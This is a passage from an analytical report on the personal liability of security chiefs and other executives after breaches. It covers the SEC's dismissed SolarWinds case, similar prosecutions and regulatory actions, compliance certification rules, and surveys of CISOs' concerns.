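The SEC had also sued over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which Brown or the company praised SolarWinds' security, for example by saying it placed a premium on the security of its products. Engelmayer dismissed these claims because the statements were puffery, the legal term for praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. An auditor can check whether a company enforces complex passwords more readily than whether it puts a premium on security. The distinction makes legal sense, but it means a company could avoid this kind of liability by publishing only slogans, which would leave its customers knowing less about how it protects their data.

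The SEC's next theory concerned risk factors, the section of a company's filings that lists what might go wrong. SolarWinds had warned investors that hackers, including those working for foreign governments, might break into its systems and damage its business. The SEC said the warning presented a known weakness as a mere possibility. Engelmayer found that SolarWinds had described the danger starkly enough, and that a company doesn't have to list its particular flaws, since doing so could help attackers.

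He also rejected the argument that SolarWinds should have revised the warning during 2020. Two customers had reported suspicious activity involving Orion that year, a part of the Department of Justice and later the security company Palo Alto Networks. SolarWinds investigated both incidents without finding the cause, and they turned out to be early signs of Sunburst. The company had already told investors that such attacks could happen, and he held that the two reports did not oblige it to say more.

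SolarWinds announced Sunburst in a filing on December 14, 2020, two days after FireEye told it about the malicious code. It wrote that the code could allow an attacker to compromise a customer's server and that up to 18,000 customers might have installed it. The SEC objected to "could," since the hackers had already attacked at least three customers. Engelmayer read the filing as a whole and decided that it conveyed how serious the attack was. SolarWinds was at an early stage of its investigation, and its share price fell by more than 16% that day, so investors evidently understood that the news was bad. The ruling matters to anyone who has to write such a filing within four business days, because it suggests that a judge may forgive an incomplete account if it is written quickly and doesn't play down the attack.

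The accounting-controls theory would have given the SEC the most power. A 1977 law, passed after companies had hidden bribes in their books, requires public companies to maintain "internal accounting controls" that, among other things, give reasonable assurance that people can access company assets only with management's permission. The SEC reasoned that SolarWinds' source code and databases were assets, and that its passwords and remote-access rules were accounting controls because they controlled access to those assets. Under this theory, weak security could violate the securities laws even if the company had not lied about it.

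Engelmayer rejected this because of the word "accounting." In his reading, the law covers the controls that keep a company's financial records accurate. He noted that almost everything a company does protects some asset, so the SEC's reading would let it regulate background checks for night guards, padlocks on storage sheds and safety at water parks. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024) describes the ruling as curtailing the agency's authority to bring such charges. The SEC had used the theory successfully a month before the ruling, when the printing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million to settle a case that rested partly on it. Other judges don't have to follow Engelmayer, but his reasoning is persuasive, and the SEC gave up its chance to appeal when it dropped the case.

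The SEC's last theory concerned disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the executives who decide what to tell investors. SolarWinds had a plan for scoring incidents by severity and passing the serious ones to top management. The SEC alleged that staff scored the two customer incidents of 2020 too low, so top management never had to consider them. Engelmayer held that a company can have a reasonable system and still make mistakes using it, and that two misjudged incidents didn't show the system was defective. A company with no scoring plan, or one that staff routinely ignored, would find this argument harder to make.

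### From settlement to dismissal

The two sides then gathered evidence on the one remaining theory. In April 2025 SolarWinds asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, available when no important fact is really in dispute. In its brief, summarized in MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025), SolarWinds claimed that the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies." If SolarWinds described the admission fairly, it damaged the SEC's case. But a company can apply a password policy routinely and still leave important systems out of it, and the Security Statement had few qualifications.

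The SEC answered in June that a jury should decide. Brown had apparently explained some of his warnings as exaggeration, and the agency argued that a defendant who disclaims "his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole'" should have a jury judge whether to believe him, according to MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025). Security chiefs do sometimes exaggerate risks to win a bigger budget. If Brown had done so, his slides would be weaker evidence that the Security Statement was false, but he would have to persuade a jury that he had misled his colleagues rather than the public.

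The case never reached a jury. On July 2, 2025, less than three weeks before a hearing on summary judgment, the parties announced a settlement in principle (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach*, 2025). The SEC's commissioners still had to approve it. Engelmayer paused the case and gave the parties until September 12 to submit the details or report on their progress (Insurance Journal, 2025). The parties never published the terms.

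On November 20, 2025, the SEC dismissed the entire case with prejudice, so it can't sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct. Neither paid a penalty or accepted any restriction. Brown had remained the company's CISO throughout, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, and SolarWinds called the result a "welcome vindication." No judge or jury had weighed the evidence, so the dismissal did not establish innocence. The attack had also led to lawsuits by shareholders. SolarWinds had earlier paid $26 million to settle a class action by investors, according to SC Media, and other shareholders had sued its directors over their oversight of security.

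### Why the SEC withdrew

The SEC has never explained its decision to dismiss the case. In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the agency wrote that it considered dismissal appropriate "in light of the foregoing, and in the exercise of its discretion." The text before that sentence only summarizes the two complaints and the 2024 ruling, and it gives the wrong dates for the first complaint and the ruling. The agency added that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case." The press notice issued the same day (SEC, 2025) repeats these phrases and gives no other reason.

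Outsiders have offered several explanations, most of them from law firms that advise companies. Morrison Foerster emphasizes that little of the case was left. The SEC would have had to persuade a jury that a technical page for customers, posted before the company had public investors, was a fraud on investors. This must have worried the agency's lawyers, especially if they had conceded that SolarWinds routinely followed its policies. But Engelmayer had already rejected the argument about customers, and the agency knew of all these weaknesses in June, when it was still asking for a trial.

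Others see a change of policy behind the dismissal. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) connects it with the new administration's priorities, including an announcement that the SEC would concentrate on "fraudulent disclosure" about cybersecurity and move away from subtler complaints about how companies describe their risks. Jenkins (2025), a securities law commentator, noted that the dismissal coincided with a report showing a marked fall in SEC actions against public companies in the 2025 fiscal year, but drew no conclusion from it. A general retreat from enforcement would make any doubtful case easier to drop. The stated priority explains less, because the subtler claims against SolarWinds had been gone for more than a year and what remained was fraudulent disclosure.

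Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* (2025) infers that the two sides had negotiated a real settlement, which must have involved fraud charges because no others were left, and that the SEC abandoned it after Margaret Ryan became director of enforcement. Ryan took the post on September 2, 2025, ten days before the settlement papers were due, and she signed the dismissal herself, which is unusual. Freshfields had filed a brief in the case for groups supporting CISOs, and one author had worked on the matter at the SEC, though the article says it uses only public information.

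Parts of this inference are weaker than they look. The long delay after September is weak evidence because a government shutdown closed most of the SEC from October 1 to November 12. Freshfields also treats the defendants' promise not to seek legal fees as a concession made to end the case, but the main law that lets people recover fees from the government excludes companies worth more than $7 million, so SolarWinds was probably giving up very little. The settlement in principle may even have been an agreement to drop the case, which the commissioners would also have had to approve.

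Ryan's arrival still fits the timing better than the other explanations. The SEC had opposed SolarWinds in June under the same administration, so the election alone doesn't explain the change. Most likely, Ryan, as the new enforcement director, inherited a narrow case with awkward evidence and decided it wasn't worth pursuing. Freshfields adds that the SEC may have felt companies had received too little warning that it would bring such a case. That reason would not protect the next company, because the SolarWinds case has now given companies that warning.

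The dismissal may not protect security chiefs from future cases. Other judges can still follow the reasoning in Engelmayer's ruling on the Security Statement, and the SEC did not disavow the theory behind it. Freshfields points out that the SEC has five years to bring a fraud case. A false security page published in December 2026 could therefore lead to a suit as late as 2031, under different commissioners and a different president. The FTC can also act against false promises to consumers, whatever the SEC decides.

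### Checking a security statement before release

According to the SEC, people at SolarWinds knew for years that parts of the Security Statement were wrong, but the company left it online. Parker Poe advises companies to align their internal risk assessments with what they tell the public. This is sound advice, but companies need a procedure for it, because engineers who know about an exception rarely read the website and the marketing managers who run it rarely see the risk assessment.

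One person, usually on the general counsel's staff, should be responsible for the statement and break it into separate factual claims. A claim is anything that a stranger with full access to the company could prove false. Claims that use words such as "all," "always" and "enforce" need special attention because a single exception can make them false. Podcast notes and sales presentations need the same treatment if they contain specific claims. The SEC sued over Brown's public remarks as well as the website, and he escaped liability for the remarks only because they were so general.

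Each claim then goes to the engineer who runs the safeguard it describes. The CISO may know only what the policy requires, while the engineer can produce the current settings, the list of people with access or the results of a recent test. The written policy records what the company wants its staff to do, so it doesn't count as evidence.

Next, someone who doesn't work for the CISO or the sales department, such as an internal auditor, should look for evidence against the claim. The auditor searches the past two years of audit findings, outside test reports, accepted risks and the CISO's presentations to management, and tests a few cases directly. At SolarWinds, this search would have turned up Brown's slides. If the CISO thinks a slide exaggerated, the CISO should correct it at this stage rather than at trial, and name the systems it applies to. The CISO and the general counsel then approve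 each claim together and keep the dated evidence.

If practice falls short of the claim, the company can repair the safeguard before publishing, narrow the claim until it is true, or leave it out. A planned repair does not justify publishing the claim. If the statement is already public, the company should remove or correct the false sentence at once, without waiting for the repair, and the general counsel should work out whether customers, investors or a regulator have relied on it. The owner should repeat the check every six months and after an acquisition, a major change of systems or a bad test result.

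Suppose a software company wants to publish this sentence: "We require multi-factor authentication for all access to customer data." Multi-factor authentication means that a user needs something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The owner finds three claims in it:

| Words | What has to be true | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "customer data" | The company knows every system that holds such data. | The data inventory, compared with a scan of the network | 14 systems, including an old reporting database that the inventory had missed |
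| "require" | Users can't skip the second step. | Exported login settings, plus attempts by the auditor to log in with only a password | 13 systems enforce it; the old database accepts a password alone |
| "all access" | The rule covers contractors and emergency accounts as well as employees. | The list of exemptions and the register of accepted risks | An outside support firm's 15 staff have an exemption until the end of the year |

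The sentence is false. The head of IT can end the support firm's exemption within a week, but replacing the old database will take six months. Somebody in sales suggests changing it to "most systems that hold customer data," which is literally true, since 13 of the 14 systems comply. The auditor then reports that the old database holds a copy of every customer's records. The new wording would still mislead, because a thief could get all those records from that one database.

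The company could disclose the exception, but that would tell attackers where to attack. It could also publish nothing for now. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, although half-truths can. Leaving the sentence out is therefore the best course, unless another rule or a contract requires the information. The CISO can answer customers who ask accurately and in confidence. Meanwhile, the company moves the old database behind a login system that requires the second step. The move takes three weeks instead of six months. The auditor then retests all 14 systems and cannot get into any of them with a password alone. The general counsel and the CISO approve the original sentence with that day's date beside it.

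## Other acts for which executives have been held personally liable

The cases against Sullivan and Brown concerned what a security chief hid or claimed about security. Prosecutors and regulators have also pursued executives for trading on news of a breach, for managing technology badly, and for assuring the government that a product was secure when it allegedly wasn't. None of these executives was a CISO, but a CISO could easily do most of the same things.

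### Trading on an undisclosed breach

Jun Ying was the CIO of a US division of Equifax at the time of its 2017 breach and, according to Fortune (2018), was next in line to become CIO of the whole company. On August 25, he texted a colleague that the breach they were working on "sounds bad. We may be the one breached." He had apparently worked this out from sensitive information he received in his job.

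The following Monday, Ying searched the web for how a 2015 breach had affected the share price of Experian, a competitor. Later that morning he exercised all his stock options and sold the 6,815 shares for over $950,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia in *Former Equifax employee sentenced for insider trading*. Equifax announced the breach on September 7 and its share price fell. By selling early, Ying avoided a loss of more than $117,000. He pleaded guilty in March 2019 and received four months in prison, a $55,000 fine and an order to pay back the loss he had avoided.

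Ying's crime was trading on important information that the public didn't have. He wasn't charged with causing or hiding the breach. Unlike Sullivan, he received a prison term. Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, an Equifax manager, also pleaded guilty to insider trading. Three senior executives, including the finance chief, sold almost $1.8 million of shares in the days after Equifax discovered the breach, but Equifax said that nobody had told them about it.

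Security staff often learn of a breach weeks before investors do. A company that bans trading only by people it has formally told about the breach will miss anyone who guesses that it happened, as Ying did. It should bar everyone working on a serious incident from trading as soon as the investigation opens, even those who think the victim is another company. Barring top executives from selling at the same time would spare them from having to prove later that they knew nothing.

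### Poor management of a regulated system

Carlos Abarca, the former CIO of the British bank TSB, paid a fine for managing a supplier badly. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computers belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca was in charge of the move and of the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had headed before joining TSB.

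TSB switched over on the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some faults lasted for months.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, focused on a letter that SABIS had sent about two weeks earlier. SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. It also cited confirmations from its suppliers, some of which it had not yet received. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA described these assurances as partly statements of good intention or expectation. Abarca vouched for the letter in one paragraph of a memo recommending the move, and the board never saw the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed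 SABIS after earlier, smaller transfers went wrong.

The PRA set the fine at £116,600 and cut it to £81,620 because Abarca settled. According to the law firm Linklaters, it was the first enforcement action against a senior manager under Britain's Senior Manager Conduct Rules. The rule he broke requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business complies with regulations. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager meant to do wrong. The PRA accepted that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the move from 2017 and that he believed the bank would move only when it was ready.

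This comes closer than the American cases to punishing an executive because a system failed, but a CIO who had tested the supplier's claims properly and still suffered an outage would have had a good defense. The rule also covers only people who hold designated senior management posts at regulated financial firms, which many CISOs do not. For CISOs who do, the safest habit is to ask a supplier which tests it ran, which ones failed and what its own suppliers left out, and then to give the directors those answers rather than a general assurance.

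### Neglect by a chief executive

Chief executives have faced personal action for neglecting security before a hack. Drizly, an American online marketplace for alcohol, had a 2020 breach that exposed data on about 2.5 million consumers. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had learned of security problems two years earlier and failed to fix them, while Drizly claimed to have appropriate protections. According to CyberScoop's *FTC holds alcohol delivery app Drizly and its CEO liable*, the complaint also faulted Rellas for neither delegating responsibility for security nor hiring an executive to run a security program, which is typically a CISO's job.

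The FTC and the two respondents settled, and the agency made its order final in January 2023. Neither respondent paid a fine. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the order requires Rellas, for ten years, to set up a security program at any business he joins as majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security, if the business collects information from more than 25,000 people.

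US courts have generally let the FTC seek an order against an individual who took part in a company's unlawful practices or had the authority to control them. A chief executive nearly always has that authority. A CISO who asked for money to fix a flaw and didn't get it has a better defense, if they kept a record of the request. An order like Rellas's would be much harder on a CISO, because it would apply at almost every later employer and might deter some from hiring the CISO.

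In Finland, prosecutors brought criminal charges against Ville Tapio, the former chief executive of the psychotherapy company Vastaamo. Its patient database, including notes from therapy sessions, was exposed to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019. An attacker then deleted the database and left a ransom message. Vastaamo did not notify the Finnish data protection authority, although European law required it to. In 2020 a hacker demanded money from the company and then from thousands of patients, and published records when many refused to pay. The stolen database held information on about 33,000 people, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

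In April 2023 the Helsinki District Court gave Tapio a three-month suspended sentence. According to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset, the court found that Vastaamo had stored patients' details and visit notes in readable form without adequate encryption. Tapio denied the charge.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him on December 18, 2025. *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026) explains that the judges faulted the company's security and found that Tapio had taken an active part in organizing its IT and had supervised the IT staff. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires "appropriate" security and lists encryption only as an example. Finnish health law did not require encryption for patient records at the time. The judges held that a person can be convicted only for breaking a clearly defined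 duty, and they found none that Tapio had clearly broken.

They ruled out the failure to notify for a different reason. The Finnish crime covers breaches of the GDPR's rules on the security of processing, and notifying a regulator is a separate duty. Failing to notify could therefore lead to a fine for the company but not to a conviction for this offense.

Hård af Segerstad calls the result a paradox, because the flexibility that lets the GDPR fit every kind of business also makes it a poor basis for prosecution. He doubts that any other officer of the company would have been convicted. The acquittal is fair, since nobody should have to guess which safeguards the criminal law requires. But it leaves Finnish prosecutors with little to use against even severe neglect until parliament makes particular safeguards compulsory. The acquittal was not final when he wrote. The deadline for seeking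 leave to appeal to the Supreme Court was February 16, 2026, and it's unclear whether anyone sought it. The hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, has a final sentence of nearly seven years.

### False assurances to government customers

Danielle Hillmer's case resembles Brown's, but her alleged false statements were made to the government and the charges are criminal. Hillmer was a senior manager at a contractor that sold a cloud platform to federal agencies. Prosecutors don't name the contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services. Its customers included the Army, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the State Department, according to the law firm WSGR in *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026).

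A cloud service that holds federal data needs authorization under the FedRAMP program. An approved outside firm checks whether the service has the required security controls, and more sensitive data requires more and stricter controls. Hillmer oversaw these assessments for the platform. Prosecutors say that between March 2020 and November 2021 she sought authorization at the highest level while knowing the platform didn't qualify.

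*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, alleges that security plans falsely listed controls such as multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented". A colleague had allegedly warned Hillmer repeatedly that the platform did not comply, and an outside firm had allegedly warned her that more than 100 controls and other requirements were not properly in place. She is also accused of showing Army officials and assessors old diagrams that included technology it no longer had, and of telling others to hide the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations.

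A grand jury indicted her in December 2025 on two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud against the government and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentences are 20 years for wire fraud, 10 for major fraud and 5 for each count of obstruction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). None of the charges depends on a breach having occurred. The obstruction counts are the most instructive for security staff because in them, prosecutors treat the private firms that carry out FedRAMP assessments as federal auditors. Deceiving a hired assessor can therefore be a federal crime if the person intended to deceive or defraud the government.

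Hillmer argued that the indictment was too vague to answer and asked the court to make prosecutors list every statement they alleged was false. Judge Loren AliKhan refused on June 17, 2026. Prosecutors had handed over more than 17 million pages of evidence, which would be little help alone, but they had also supplied an index of the key documents and named five groups of controls. The case had not reached trial by then, and the allegations remain unproven.

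If the allegations against Hillmer are true, her conduct was much worse than anything the SEC alleged against Brown. She would have told officials who relied on her documents that missing safeguards were complete, after colleagues had told her otherwise. A security manager who faces a failed assessment can usually mark a control as "partly implemented," attach a plan to finish it, and accept that the sale may be late.

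### Signed compliance certificates in New York

New York has made it easier to trace a false assurance to the person who gave it. By April 15 each year, every financial firm covered by the state's cybersecurity regulation must file either a certificate that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the firm failed to meet and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete. Since 2024, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its CISO have both had to sign the filing. The firm must base a certificate on adequate records and keep those records for five years.

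A CISO who can't honestly sign the certificate can sign the acknowledgment instead. Suppose a lender has multi-factor authentication everywhere except on a system that holds half its customers' records. The certificate covers the previous year, so the CISO shouldn't sign it just because the chief executive expects the gap to close in May. Signing the acknowledgment may attract the regulator's attention, but it puts the CISO in a far better position if intruders use the gap.

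The state's best-known penalties over these certificates have been against companies. In 2021, National Securities Corporation, a brokerage that also sold insurance, paid $3 million in a settlement that covered a false certificate for 2019 and other failings. There appears to be no published penalty against an individual for signing a false certificate. But knowingly filing a false document with a public office can be a crime in New York, and a prosecutor could identify whom to question from the certificate's two signatures.

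### Managers' liability under the EU's NIS2 directive

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, sets minimum cybersecurity rules mainly for medium and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Their management bodies must approve the security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the organization breaks the rules on those measures.

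The directive leaves the form of that liability largely to national law. Under Germany's version, in force since December 2025, managers who neglect these duties are liable to their own company for the damage. If earlier orders to one of the most important organizations have failed, an authority can also seek to ban its chief executive or legal representative from managerial work until the organization fixes the problem. Finland's law, in force since April 2025, lets regulators restrict senior management roles after repeated serious failures, as Hård af Segerstad notes.

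Most CISOs aren't members of the management body, so NIS2 mainly exposes their bosses to liability. This gives a CISO some leverage, since directors who must approve the security measures have a reason to ask what is missing. A CISO with real authority to make decisions for the organization could still be liable under some national laws.

No regulator appears to have used these powers against a named manager yet. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing their laws, so enforcement has barely begun. NIS2 might not have changed the result for Tapio. Hård af Segerstad points out that Finland's data protection offense doesn't refer to the new law and that the law's duties are fairly general.

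### The duty to report warning signs

Company law can make an officer liable for ignoring a warning even if no security rule applies. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about many of the largest US companies, ruled on this in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's former global head of human resources, alleging that he failed to act on signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself.

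Delaware courts had long held that directors must oversee the company. Laster held that officers have a similar duty, usually limited to their own area. An officer must make a good-faith effort to collect the information needed to run that area, and must deal with serious warning signs or report them upward. To win, shareholders must show bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring the duty, and not just carelessness. Laster was deciding only whether the claim against Fairhurst could go ahead, not whether the allegations were true.

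The same reasoning would apply to a CISO. A CISO who mistakenly judges a flaw to be minor has not acted in bad faith, but one who knows that intruders are copying customers' records and keeps this from the chief executive until after bonuses are paid may well have. Shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company.

The suit against SolarWinds' directors shows how hard bad faith is to prove. After the Sunburst attack, pension funds that owned shares accused the directors of failing to oversee security. They said the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the roughly two years between the share sale and the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, in September 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

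Glasscock thought the board's oversight was poor, but he did not find a complete failure. The board had given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity, and one of them had heard a presentation on it in early 2019. The shareholders did not show that the directors had deliberately ignored a warning of imminent danger or that the company had broken a cybersecurity law. Glasscock treated how much effort a company puts into keeping out criminals as mainly a business decision unless a law sets the requirement.

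The directors were safer partly because the bad news had not reached them. Laster's later ruling puts an officer who had the news and didn't pass it on at risk of liability. Directors of a New York financial firm also have less protection than SolarWinds' directors did, because the state's regulation sets requirements for the security program and for the directors' oversight of it.

### Comparing the acts and outcomes

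The main cases against individuals, including Sullivan's and Brown's, fall into three groups according to the alleged act:

| Person and post | Act | Forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Sullivan, security chief of Uber | Deceit: hiding a breach during an FTC inquiry | US criminal court | Conviction; three years' probation and a $50,000 fine |
| Timothy Brown, security chief of SolarWinds | Alleged deceit: false public claims about security | US civil court | Dismissal at the SEC's request; no penalty |
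| Danielle Hillmer, senior manager at Accenture Federal Services | Alleged deceit: false assurances to assessors and agencies | US criminal court | Still before trial in June 2026 |
| Jun Ying, CIO of an Equifax division | Trading before the company disclosed a breach | US criminal court | Guilty plea; four months in prison and a $55,000 fine |
| Carlos Abarca, CIO of TSB | Neglect: poor oversight of a supplier | UK bank regulator | Settlement; £81,620 fine |
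| James Cory Rellas, chief executive of Drizly | Alleged neglect of known security problems | FTC | Settlement; ten-year order and no fine |
| Ville Tapio, chief executive of Vastaamo | Alleged neglect: unencrypted patient records | Finnish criminal courts | Conviction in 2023; acquittal on appeal in 2025 |

No executive in these seven cases was punished simply because a breach occurred. Four cases ended in a penalty or order that still stands, one for deceit (Sullivan), one for insider trading (Ying) and two for neglect (Abarca and Rellas). Abarca's case involved a failed computer migration rather than a hack, so Rellas is the only one under a lasting order for neglecting security before a breach. He settled, so no judge ruled on the claim against him. The only neglect case that went through the courts ended in Tapio's acquittal.

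Both security chiefs in the table were accused of deceit. That fits the law in these cases, since a lie is easier to define than adequate security. It also fits how most companies divide power, since the chief executive can usually decide how much to spend on security and the CISO knows which weaknesses remain.

These are the prominent cases, and regulators may have disciplined others without publicizing it. No security chief seems to have been newly charged over a breach in 2026. The closest case is the indictment of Monserate Fernandez, the former CIO of New York City's Independent Budget Office, which the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A., DOI Commiss. Announce Indictment of Former IBO Employee* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Fernandez of downloading more than 4,000 files after losing the job, which would be a crime regardless of the position held.

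## Protecting security chiefs and keeping them candid

Known cases against individual executives are rare, but most security chiefs say they worry about their own liability. Companies should care about this because they depend on the CISO to tell them bad news. Fear of prosecution might make a CISO report a breach sooner, but it might also make them stop writing things down.

### Whether personal liability makes CISOs more honest

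The case for charging individuals is that an executive who could go to prison has a much stronger reason to disclose a breach than one whose company would only be fined. If a company hides a breach and a regulator fines it years later, the shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who hid it may have left. The SEC fined four companies over poor disclosures related to the SolarWinds attack, as Smalley notes in *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*, but it charged no executives in those cases.

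Liability can also give a CISO leverage. A chief executive can more easily overrule a CISO who says that leaving a breach out of a report would be unwise than one who says it would be a crime and refuses to take part. New York's compliance certificates give CISOs this kind of leverage, since a financial firm can't properly file one without the CISO's signature.

Critics reply that personal liability punishes security chiefs for being honest. In the SolarWinds case, 30 current and former CISOs filed a brief opposing the SEC. According to American Banker, they accused the agency of trying to "weaponize" Brown's frank internal evaluations and said this would "chill internal discussions and candid self-assessments." They also predicted that such cases would worsen the shortage of security staff and make companies less willing to work with the government. After the dismissal, SolarWinds said it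 hoped the result would ease these concerns.

Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, took part in Sullivan's appeal as outside parties (Ninth Circuit, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). After he lost, the Security Innovation Network warned that the decision could discourage companies and well-meaning hackers from disclosing software flaws (Dinzeo, *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*, 2025). So far the bug bounty business doesn't seem to have suffered. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, paid researchers $81 million in the year to mid-2025, which ended only a few months after the appeal decision but well over two years after Sullivan's conviction.

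The fear that legal action will make CISOs less candid fits the SolarWinds case better than the Uber case. Prosecutors won Sullivan's conviction with evidence that he had hidden a theft, and a CISO can avoid the same outcome by being more candid. The SEC, however, relied on Brown's candid slides. Those slides created legal risk because they differed from what SolarWinds was telling the public, so the remedy was to correct the public claims and keep writing the slides.

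The 30 CISOs answered that public disclosures are "not typically" a CISO's responsibility. That is a fair point about annual reports, which Brown didn't sign, but a weaker one about the Security Statement. Engelmayer, going by the SEC's allegations, described Brown as "primarily responsible for creating and approving" that statement.

Critics also complain that prosecutors go after the people with the least power. It does look unfair that Kalanick was not charged, but Sullivan was hardly powerless. The complaint supports charging chief executives too more than it supports charging nobody.

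### What CISOs say in surveys

In Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries for Splunk in July and August 2025, when the SEC's case against Brown was on hold but not yet over. Splunk doesn't give the wording of the question, so respondents may have been thinking of prison, a lawsuit or losing their jobs.

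Proofpoint, another company that sells security products, found almost no change on a similar subject. In its *2025 Voice of the CISO Report* (2025), 67% of CISOs felt they were held personally accountable when an incident occurred, compared with 66% in 2024 and 62% in 2023. The research firm Censuswide polled 1,600 CISOs for the report in March 2025, 100 in each of 16 countries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. The SEC sued Brown between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so the suit doesn't seem to have changed the answers much. But a CISO can feel accountable to a boss without fearing legal action.

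Large swings in these surveys are suspect. The share of CISOs who told Proofpoint that they saw eye to eye with their board rose from 62% in 2023 to 84% in 2024, fell to 64% in 2025 and rose again to 85% in the latest edition (Proofpoint, 2026). Relations between CISOs and thousands of boards are unlikely to have shifted that much three times in three years. The rise of 22 percentage points in worry about liability in Splunk's survey may also be noise.

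Splunk has also corrected one of the figures discussed earlier, that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive. According to the revised version of Splunk's *The path to digital resilience starts with your board* (2025), 82% *interact* directly with the chief executive, which is a much weaker claim. Splunk withdrew a 2023 figure as "not applicable." The apparent jump in direct reporting therefore probably never happened.

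In the same report, about 21% of CISOs said they had been pressured not to report a compliance issue, though the figure doesn't show how many gave in. This finding is more useful because it concerns their experience rather than their fears. If it is even roughly right, many CISOs could benefit from the leverage that personal liability is supposed to give them.

Another 59% said they would become a whistleblower if their organization was ignoring compliance requirements. In the 2026 survey, only 44.3% of CISOs in Australia and New Zealand said they would, although the question described worse conduct: an organization "wilfully ignoring" security best practice or compliance requirements and putting the business at risk (SecurityBrief New Zealand, *AI drives rising risk & burnout for ANZ security chiefs*, 2026). The percentages published for the two countries all fit a sample of exactly 70 people,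 which would make that 31 CISOs. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be anywhere from a third to a little over half. Telling a pollster that one would blow the whistle also carries none of the risk of doing it.

### What companies have changed

There is much less evidence about what CISOs and companies have done. CISO pay grew by 6.7% in 2025, down from 8.4% the year before, according to the pay survey described in Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Execs Get Insurance, Legal Counsel Perks Amid Higher Risks* (2025). If fear of prosecution were driving many people out of the job, companies would probably have to raise pay faster to fill it. But pay also depends on budgets and the wider job market, so the slower growth is only weak evidence against such an exodus.

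Companies seem to be offering more protection. In the same survey, 70% of CISOs were covered by their company's directors and officers insurance, up from 40% a year earlier. One in five had access to outside lawyers, and one in ten received media training. The 30-point rise in coverage may partly reflect a change in who responded, but an increase is believable.

In Proofpoint's 2025 survey, 65% of CISOs said their organization had taken steps to protect them from personal liability. The share was lowest in financial services, at 53%. That is worrying for CISOs at New York financial firms, who have to sign a compliance filing every year.

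Nobody appears to have tested the critics' most important prediction, that CISOs would write less down. A researcher could compare the number of written risk assessments that boards received before and after October 2023, when the SEC sued Brown. Companies would have to share these records, and the companies whose CISOs had stopped writing things down would be the least likely to agree.

### Losing the job after a breach

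A CISO deciding whether to admit a breach may have more to fear from their employer than from prosecutors. Banker and Feng describe their study of CIO departures, mentioned earlier, in a post for LSE. They followed the highest-ranking IT officer at 348 firms from 2008 to 2016. Breaches caused by deficient systems, such as an unpatched server, made CIOs more likely to lose their jobs, but insider fraud and human errors, such as losing a laptop, did not. Chief executives tended to lose their jobs after both system failures and human errors, and finance chiefs after neither.

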